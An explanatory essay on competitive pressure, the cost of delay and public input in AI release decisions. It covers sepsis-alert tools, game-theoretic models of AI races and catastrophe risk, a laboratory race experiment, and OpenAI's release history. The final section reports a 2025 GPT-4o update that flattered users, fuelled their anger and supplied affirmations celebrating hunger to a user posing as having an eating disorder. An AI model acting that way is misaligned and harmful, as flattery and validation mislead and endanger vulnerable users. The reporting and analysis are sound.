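# Competition, the cost of delay and public input in decisions about AI

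## What speed, delay and public input mean in decisions about AI

Many decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) concern pace, such as when a company releases a new model, how soon a hospital may use a diagnostic tool, or how quickly a city allows driverless cars on its streets. The people who live with the results often have no say until afterwards. There are two main reasons to move before consulting them. One is competitive pressure, the push to move faster because a rival firm or state may otherwise get ahead. The other is the opportunity cost of delay, the benefit people lose while a useful technology is unavailable to them. The two are easy to confuse because a company under competitive pressure has an incentive to cite the opportunity cost of delay, but they have different causes and remedies.

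### Two reasons to hurry

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, a language model that topped industry leaderboards. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, responded with an internal "code red", which delayed several projects and moved staff and computing power to the company's main product, ChatGPT. OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.2, on December 11, less than a month after its predecessor. Sun (2025) relays a report in The Verge that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and brought it forward. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, disputed the connection, saying the code red had helped but was not the reason for the date (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*); test customers had already had the model for several weeks. Both accounts may be true, since a firm can spend many months building a model and still choose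 the release week in response to a rival.

A somewhat later launch would probably have done users little harm, since they could use Gemini 3 in the meantime, but OpenAI stood to lose customers to Google. Much of the loss from waiting under competitive pressure similarly falls on the firm that waits and does little harm to anyone else.

Competition can also push every firm to move faster than any of them wants. Suppose two firms would both prefer that they each test for six more months rather than release now. Each expects to lose its customers if it waits while the other releases, and to win the other's customers if it releases while the other waits. Each firm then does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and end up with an outcome they like less than if both had waited. Formal race models make this argument precise.

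AI companies' public statements fit the pattern. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace. That September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and that their proposals depend on cooperation between rivals and, to an extent, on regulation. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies described the same pressure on countries. A company gives up nothing by saying it would slow down if others did, so these statements are weak evidence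 of what any company would do. They are better evidence that few in the industry expect a company to slow down without a promise that rivals will do the same.

Delaying a useful AI system means going without its benefits, even when there is no competitor. Sepsis, the body's overwhelming reaction to infection, kills at least 350,000 adults in US hospitals each year, and early treatment is very important. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, a system that monitors patients' electronic records and alerts staff to likely cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in 2026. Four years earlier, a study at five hospitals had found that sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that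 there were 3.3 fewer deaths per hundred patients when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, but notes that the study did not randomise how clinicians responded, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. If the prompt response caused the whole gap, it saved about one patient in thirty, and a hospital that would have used the tool well but waited for clearance lost roughly that proportion of patients to the delay.

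### Testing for safety and asking who benefits

That calculation holds only for a tool that works. Patients would have lost little by waiting for the Epic Sepsis Model, which health systems adopted widely. It reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, explains that the figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model had largely learned to detect the doctors' suspicions. In an outside evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays, it caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

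Safety testing checks whether a system works as intended without causing unacceptable harm. Benefit assessment examines who gains and who loses from a deployment, and by how much. Regulators often require less than either term suggests. The FDA cleared TREWS through a route that requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Mirugwe, 96.4% of AI medical devices in the US went through that route without evidence from clinical trials. A system's safety and benefits can also vary from place to place. One algorithm for detecting diabetic eye disease found 87% of cases in validation but 60–80% in public clinics in northern India, partly because the clinics' cameras produced lower-quality images. In the worst setting, it correctly identified only 14% of healthy patients.

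Uneven results like these raise the question of distributional harm, which occurs when worse-off groups end up with less than they would have had on a slower path, even if they have more than they do today. Suppose a district has 100 cases of eye disease a year, and doctors now find 50. An imported tool, installed at once, would find 60. A version adapted to local cameras would find 80 but take two years to prepare. Over five years, the fast path would find 300 cases and the slow path 340, so the district would miss 40 diagnoses by moving fast. If the adaptation took four years, the slow path would find only 280, and the fast path would be better. The two paths break even at three years and four months. These figures assume that nobody improves the imported tool once it is in use, and people on either side of a real dispute will contest assumptions like this. Any claim of distributional harm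 rests on an estimate, because nobody observes the path not taken.

### From opinion polls to binding votes

Democratic input is any process by which affected people or their representatives influence a decision. Some forms include deliberation, in which participants weigh evidence and arguments together before deciding. The forms also differ in how far they bind the decision-maker.

| Form | How it works | Hold on the decision |
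|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample of people answers set questions, usually without discussion | None |
| Company consultation | A firm chooses a question and collects views from users or the public | Usually advisory |
| Citizens' assembly | A panel drawn by lot hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations | Whatever the sponsor promised beforehand |
| Permit hearing | Residents comment on a particular project before an agency rules on it | The agency must hear them but can usually overrule them; its ruling binds the applicant |
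| Legislation | Elected representatives debate and vote | Binding |

Public input processes with the same format can give the public different amounts of power. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) grade arrangements by how much authority an organisation has handed over, using the example of rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people. At the lowest level, a company writes the rules alone. At the next, it asks a public panel for recommendations and interprets them as it sees fit. It can also let the panel write the rules, either keeping a veto under conditions fixed in advance or, at a higher level, giving up the veto. Above that, it commits to a binding process that starts automatically when a stated condition is met. At the highest level, public bodies also decide when and how such processes run.

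The automatic trigger matters most when time is short, because an optional panel is the easiest item to drop from a crowded release schedule. It is harder for a company to skip a panel it has committed to convening whenever a new model is due for release.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding force to an unrepresentative or poorly informed public process can lock in a bad decision. Opening a process to everyone also does not ensure that everyone affected takes part. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues note in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that channels such as public comment and litigation have long favoured organised groups with money. They also argue that input has to affect what an institution does, which a well-attended hearing does not guarantee.

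### Too early to know, too late to change

Even a willing public faces a problem of timing, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980 and which is now named after him. People can easily change a technology early in its life, before they know what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, other industries and habits had developed around the car.

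Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict the harms cannot tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. He advises, more modestly, keeping some correctable options among those under development.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that societies have coped well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, since even a disruptive invention emits pollutants that chemists already understand. They have also coped well when engineers could build precaution into a system, as in civil aviation. They have struggled when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when its capabilities are broad and poorly defined.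 AI presents both easier and harder cases. The exhaust from a data centre's generators is a familiar hazard, and regulators can learn about driverless cars from crash records. The effects of a general-purpose chatbot on schooling or work are much harder to foresee.

The value of waiting depends on whether people can undo the decision. Gans (2024) shows this with a two-period model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In each period, a planner acting for society chooses how widely to adopt AI. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* per period, but with probability *μ* it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner can discover the damage only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. The planner weights the second period by a discount factor *δ*.

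If the planner could learn nothing, adoption would be worthwhile whenever the chance of damage, *μ*, was below *b*/*d*, the benefit divided by the damage. When the planner can withdraw the technology, immediate full adoption is worthwhile up to a higher limit, (1+*δ*)*b*/(*d*+*δb*), where *δ* is the discount factor, because early use reveals whether to continue. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff it states implies a plus.) When withdrawal is impossible, full adoption at the start is best only up to *b*/((1+*δ*)*d*−*δb*). With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is a 25% chance of damage without learning, 39% if the planner can learn and withdraw the technology, and 15% if the planner can learn but not withdraw it. Above 15%, a planner who cannot withdraw the technology should begin with a partial rollout, or with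 none if damage is likely enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) conclude more cautiously in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that adoption should be gradual and usually slow at first. They differ from Gans mainly because their model assumes that society learns about the risks as time passes, whereas Gans's assumes that it learns by using the technology. Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps someone write malicious code, but not what a decade of AI tutoring does to a school system. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, concludes that a pause is worth having if people use it to learn about the harms.

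A middle course is to cap how much the technology may grow in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, prove that this gives society the best worst-case result in a model that allows for learning both by use and by waiting, and in which the firm in charge may not bear all the harm it causes. The model has a single firm, so it leaves out competitive pressure. Organisations can apply similar reasoning to their own purchases. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying AI at once, waiting, and running a limited pilot, which provides experience without a full commitment. The pilot is worthwhile only if the organisation can really decline to go further.

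### Must progress, participation and safety conflict?

The Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, describes a "transformative technology trilemma". It says that people who think about powerful technologies tend to assume they must give up progress, public participation or safety. Those who give up safety trust markets and let risks multiply. Those who give up participation entrust the technology to a few supposedly responsible companies or states, sacrificing legitimacy and rights. Those who give up progress gain local control but may forgo things people need, such as new medicines. The organisation hopes for a fourth path that keeps all three.

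That path is logically possible, and the sepsis tools offer some support for it. Nurses and intensive-care doctors helped shape TREWS from the beginning, and Mirugwe thinks this was a major reason it did better than the Epic model. But the two systems also differed in other ways, and consulting hospital staff is much easier than consulting the public.

The goods do conflict when time is short. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* acknowledges that it is hard to build collective decision-making that keeps up with AI. The remedy depends on why time is short. If firms are hurrying because of one another, an agreement to slow down together could make room for public input, and the public would give up only the benefits that the slower pace postpones. If patients are dying, each month of consultation does harm even when no rival exists, and a quicker process or a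 reversible pilot that runs alongside the consultation may be better. The trilemma therefore holds only under particular pressures, and whether it applies has to be checked case by case.

### Five questions for each case

1. **Who wanted speed, and why?** A company may cite lost benefits when its main worry is a rival. One check is whether it would still hurry if the rival stopped.
2. **What input did the decision-makers skip or ignore?** Skipping a hearing is a different failure from holding one and disregarding it, and some decisions never had a channel for the people affected.
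3. **What did haste or delay cost?** The answer needs a benefit assessment and a realistic alternative, since delaying a useless tool costs nothing.
4. **Who bore that cost?** An average gain can hide a loss to people who would have done better on a slower path, or to people who could least afford to wait.
5. **Could anyone undo the decision?** A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that others have downloaded. Some choices are reversible on paper and not in practice, because jobs, contracts and habits have come to depend on them.

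## Models and experiments on racing

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when rivals will hurry even though they would all prefer caution. This depends on a few quantities, mainly how much the loser of a race loses and how quickly each side can see what the other is doing.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms compete to finish a powerful AI system, and the winner gets a prize worth 1. Each chooses to be careful or fast. A careful winner has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a fast winner has a 20% chance. A disaster destroys the prize. Firms that make the same choice each win half the time, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time.

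If both firms are careful, each expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. If both are fast, each expects 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. If one is fast and the other is careful, the fast firm expects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the careful firm expects 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19.

| A firm's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 0.475 | 0.19 |
| Firm is fast | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Each firm gets a higher payoff from being fast, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, being fast yields 0.64 and being careful yields 0.475. If the rival is fast, the payoffs are 0.40 and 0.19. Both firms therefore choose to be fast, which raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 20%, although both would prefer the outcome in which both are careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms being fast is the only Nash equilibrium, or stable pair of choices, meaning that neither firm can gain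 by changing its own choice alone.

The loser of a race usually still gains something, however. A firm that comes second can sell a similar product, and its staff and shareholders benefit from any medicines or growth that the winner's system brings. Suppose the loser keeps 80% of the value of a rival's safe win. If both firms are careful, each now gets 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.855. A firm that rushes against a careful rival gets only 0.792, so mutual care is stable. But if both firms rush, each gets 0.72, and a firm that switched to care on its own would get 0.702, so mutual haste is stable too.

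Each firm now wants to do what it expects the other to do, so they have a coordination problem. A credible promise to be careful can solve it, whereas in the first version each firm would gain by breaking the promise. With these numbers, a firm does better by being careful if it sees more than a 22% chance that its rival will be careful, so not much trust is needed. Even with the same technology and dangers, the only stable outcome is for both firms to rush if the loser keeps less than about 58% of the value, and for both to be careful if the loser keeps more than 87.5%.

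### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, report 2013, journal article 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses any safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

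A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, as in the first version of the two-firm example. The second version corresponds to *e* = 0.2. A large *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

When none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, from the extra risk in cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Adding teams increases the danger because each team wins less often, so its own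 corner-cutting is less likely to cause a disaster, while the gain from moving up in the race stays the same.

When each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the most risk. When everyone knows everything, the size of the lead matters. A second-placed team that is *Δ* behind can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by at least *Δ*. It would get at most *s* − *Δ* by doing so, against *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, and it gives up trying once the leader's safety is down to *Δ*/*e*. A leader with a close rival therefore takes almost no precautions. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

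| Teams | Enmity *e* | Skill range *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak and reckless winner. Surprisingly, the risk in every row is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and *µ*.

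Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of total ignorance on the ground that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That was reasonable in 2013, but companies now compare their released models on public leaderboards, which brings them closer to the last column. In the model, every team also chooses only once, with no chance to watch the others and respond, and this is the main reason for the pessimistic results about information.

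Later work supports the result on the number of competitors but qualifies it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable people across cognitive tasks. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also slow firms down, because a firm may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experiment at no cost to itself. They expect premature launches when moving first brings a large advantage, especially if the firms' technologies are similar.

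### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how real people play. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, nearly all of whom played in pairs. Each participant played a company in a technological race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development moved it forward by 1.5.

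In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split them. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

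Participants chose Unsafe in 58% of the decisions analysed. Neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses was supported. People took as many risks with a 90% maximum as with a 60% one, and their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. Participants in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often (64%, against 56% in each of the other groups), but the researchers added that group later and it had a different mix of nationalities. The difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits.

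The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, being one step behind corresponds to a 57% chance of choosing Unsafe instead of 50%. The estimate was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated association was reversed. Averaged over all situations, players who were behind showed no clear tendency to take more risks.

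The evidence for imitation is stronger. The odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had played it. But in a regression that gave each pair its own baseline, the estimate shrank by about half and fell just short of statistical significance, so the association may partly reflect differences between pairs.

The payoffs help to explain why so many people took risks. In a nine-round game where both players always choose Safe, they tie and each earns 59 units. If one player switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins outright and expects to earn about 103 units, even with a maximum risk of 60%. The game awards the whole prize for a lead of half a step, which few markets do.

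An experiment like this can show that ordinary people, including cautious ones, will take risks when the rules reward a lead, and that they respond to each other, but not how often companies would do the same, because companies have boards, regulators and reputations, and can talk to each other. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the worry about AI is that everyone shares the danger. The experiment had no group that developed the technology alone, so it cannot measure how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

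### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a calibrated model of three labs in a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, but it also prolongs exposure to risky systems.

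The model asks how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Hazard here is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, added up over the period, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%. Labs that maximised their joint value would accept a further month if it removed 0.25 percentage points of hazard. A racing lab demands 8.3, for three reasons:

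- **Discounting** adds 0.25, because later profits are worth less than earlier ones.
- **Shared hazard** adds 0.50, because a catastrophe at one lab ruins all three, and each lab ignores the losses its own speed imposes on the other two.
- **The contest** adds 7.5, because arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

The hurdle is *r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value, which Gan sets at one half. The parameter *κ* measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. At its value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

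| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores most of the damage it might do will take larger risks for the same prize.

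These figures describe a scenario, with the 18 months and the 75% taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The model sets the contest effect at the size that makes this choice rational, after allowing for discounting and shared hazard. If the labs think the danger is much smaller, a weaker contest is enough to explain their speed. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share drops to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%, but these are for AI in general, not for a takeoff at full speed.

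The model is more useful for estimating what restraint by one lab achieves. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three labs. This helps to explain why Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause and why companies called for a joint slowdown in 2026. Safety spending alone also reduces the risk less than one might expect, because the labs respond by racing faster. When every lab has to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk falls only to 54%.

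### What firms can see of each other

Restraint may be easier to sustain if firms can watch and respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The model compares two possible equilibria, racing and pacing. If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium, and if it is high, only pacing is. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, as in the second version of the two-firm example.

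Under pacing, two evenly matched firms develop at full speed until they reach the limit of what safety research can handle, then advance in step with it. If they are already somewhat past that limit, they pause until safety research catches up, but if they are far past it, they race. If one firm pulls ahead, the other races to close the gap, which limits what the leader can gain. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

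Hidden capabilities weaken the truce between firms. AI companies have unreleased internal models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before a firm's progress becomes visible and begins to affect profits and risk. A firm that breaks the truce can use the lag to build a lead before its rival notices. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes breaking the truce more tempting.

The earlier finding that information makes races more dangerous applies to teams that choose once, which can use the information only to work out how much safety they must sacrifice to win. Firms that keep choosing can instead use it to check that a rival is still holding back, and to respond if it isn't. Gan finds that labs would slow to the jointly best pace if each published its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some work, and foreign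 rivals would read the findings too.

Better monitoring does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point at which further development would raise the risk of disaster by a larger proportion than it raises profits. If they detect this too slowly, an endless race becomes self-enforcing and disaster is certain. If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other is a type that never stops, two perfectly rational firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. When the suspicion is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

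### Do states have to race?

Advocates of a national race to AGI describe relations between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) trace the argument to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or will be. Under these assumptions, a state would rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as racing alone, nobody racing, both racing, and holding back alone.

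Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four assumptions and argue that racing is still a bad choice. A state that rushes is more likely to lose control of its own systems, and a rival that expects to be dominated has a reason to start a war before the race ends. If a race is likely enough to end in catastrophe, holding back while the other state races is no longer the worst outcome, and the dilemma disappears. They then question whether the winner could dominate the losers, and point out that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible.

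Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also note that the United States might start a race and lose it.

The moratorium model of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, puts numbers on the choice. Two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause. The main variable is *C*, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about who would win, the model's formulas give two thresholds:

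- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win. They also change if one state is ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause once *C* passes about 1.4, even if its rival is racing, while the rival keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values "Subversion", because the leader's caution gives the laggard an opening.

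Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction will probably put *C* well above 1.6. But the model assumes that a pause removes the whole risk of catastrophe and that somebody still wins the full prize, with no loss from waiting. If a mutual pause reduced the prize by a fifth, the threshold for mutual restraint would rise from 1.6 to about 2.4. The model also has only two states, which choose only once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of the danger have been rising since 2023, but a government that considers the danger small will race however large it really is.

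The best reply to the case for restraint is that mutual restraint would be better, but it is unclear how either side could know that the other was keeping to it. Critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion a few weeks before prominent researchers called for a ban in October 2025. *Racing to Ruin* strengthens this reply. It finds that where detection is slow or trust is low, states that would both rather stop can still end up in an endless race, and it suggests that this may also apply to the two countries.

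That reply shows that restraint may fail, but not that racing is always in a state's interest. A state that considers catastrophe bad enough does better to pause, even alone. Between the two thresholds, better ways of verifying what a rival is doing could change the outcome, and spending money on them may improve a state's security more than spending the same amount on speed.

### The people who share the hazard

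Most of these models leave out the public and count only the payoffs to the players, which are firms, teams or governments. In a disaster, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model lose only the value of success, and the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lose only their future profits. Gan's "coordinated" pace is the best one for the labs, without counting losses to outsiders or benefits to customers. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single rational actor, but admit that a government facing an election may favour the short term over its country's interest.

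The omitted losses can be large. Suppose that, in the first version of the two-firm example, a disaster causes people outside the firms a loss worth 10 times the prize. Mutual haste reduces the firms' combined expected payoff by 0.15, from 0.95 to 0.80. It raises the expected loss to everyone else by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2, which is ten times the firms' loss. An agreement that was ideal for both firms could therefore still be too fast for the public. It could also be too slow, given the opportunity cost of delay, which is central to Nick Bostrom's calculation of when to build superintelligence.

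The public can still change firms' incentives through law. In the first version of the example, mutual care becomes a stable outcome if a firm that causes a disaster must pay damages of more than about 1.2 times the prize. Above about 2.3 times, it is the only stable outcome. These figures assume that the firm survives and that a court still exists to make it pay. Those conditions are least likely to hold in the disasters that worry people most, so for those the public would need a say before the race begins.

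## OpenAI's release decisions, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1

Race models predict that a firm with a close rival will skimp on precautions. OpenAI's record only partly fits that prediction. According to its staff, the company rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o in May 2024 to meet a launch date. In April 2025 it released an update that flattered users, apparently through misjudgement, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it shelved a new model that had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

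### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. The model worked with speech and images as well as text, and free ChatGPT users also got access, so they would have been worse off if OpenAI had delayed it. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

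That July, The Washington Post reported that the tests had taken a single week. According to the Sun Journal's version of the story, employees had complained about the schedule. Many expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* cites three people familiar with the matter, who said that safety staff felt pressure to meet a date set by the company's leaders. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

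The company conceded much less. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and acknowledged only that the launch had been stressful for employees, according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*. An anonymous member of the preparedness team thought the team had enough time to complete the tests. But a team representative also admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*.

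The two sides therefore largely agree that the schedule was tight but disagree about whether it mattered. All these accounts come from one newspaper investigation that relied heavily on anonymous sources. Outsiders could not check the results at the time because OpenAI did not publish its report on the model's safety tests, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), until August 8, almost three months after the launch.

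People who later sued OpenAI make a stronger claim. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company and Sam Altman in a California court. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that Altman brought the launch forward after learning of Google's date, cutting months of planned safety testing to a week. That November, other plaintiffs filed seven more suits with similar allegations, and OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he had misused the product. By the end of 2025, no court had ruled on whether the testing was adequate.

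The plaintiffs argue that Google's event shortened the testing and that the short testing led to the harm. The press reports support the first claim only partly, since they show that leaders set a date but not why they chose it. They support the second even less. The tests that staff described were for catastrophic risks, and running them longer would probably have revealed little about how the model would treat a distressed teenager over months of conversation. A later launch would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to test for that.

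### The update that passed its tests

In OpenAI's next well-known failure, tests missed a problem even though nobody reported a rush. Engineers train a chatbot partly by reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using, among other things, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's review of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

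The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things | Generally good |
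| A/B test | How a small number of users responded to the update | They seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some thought it felt slightly off |
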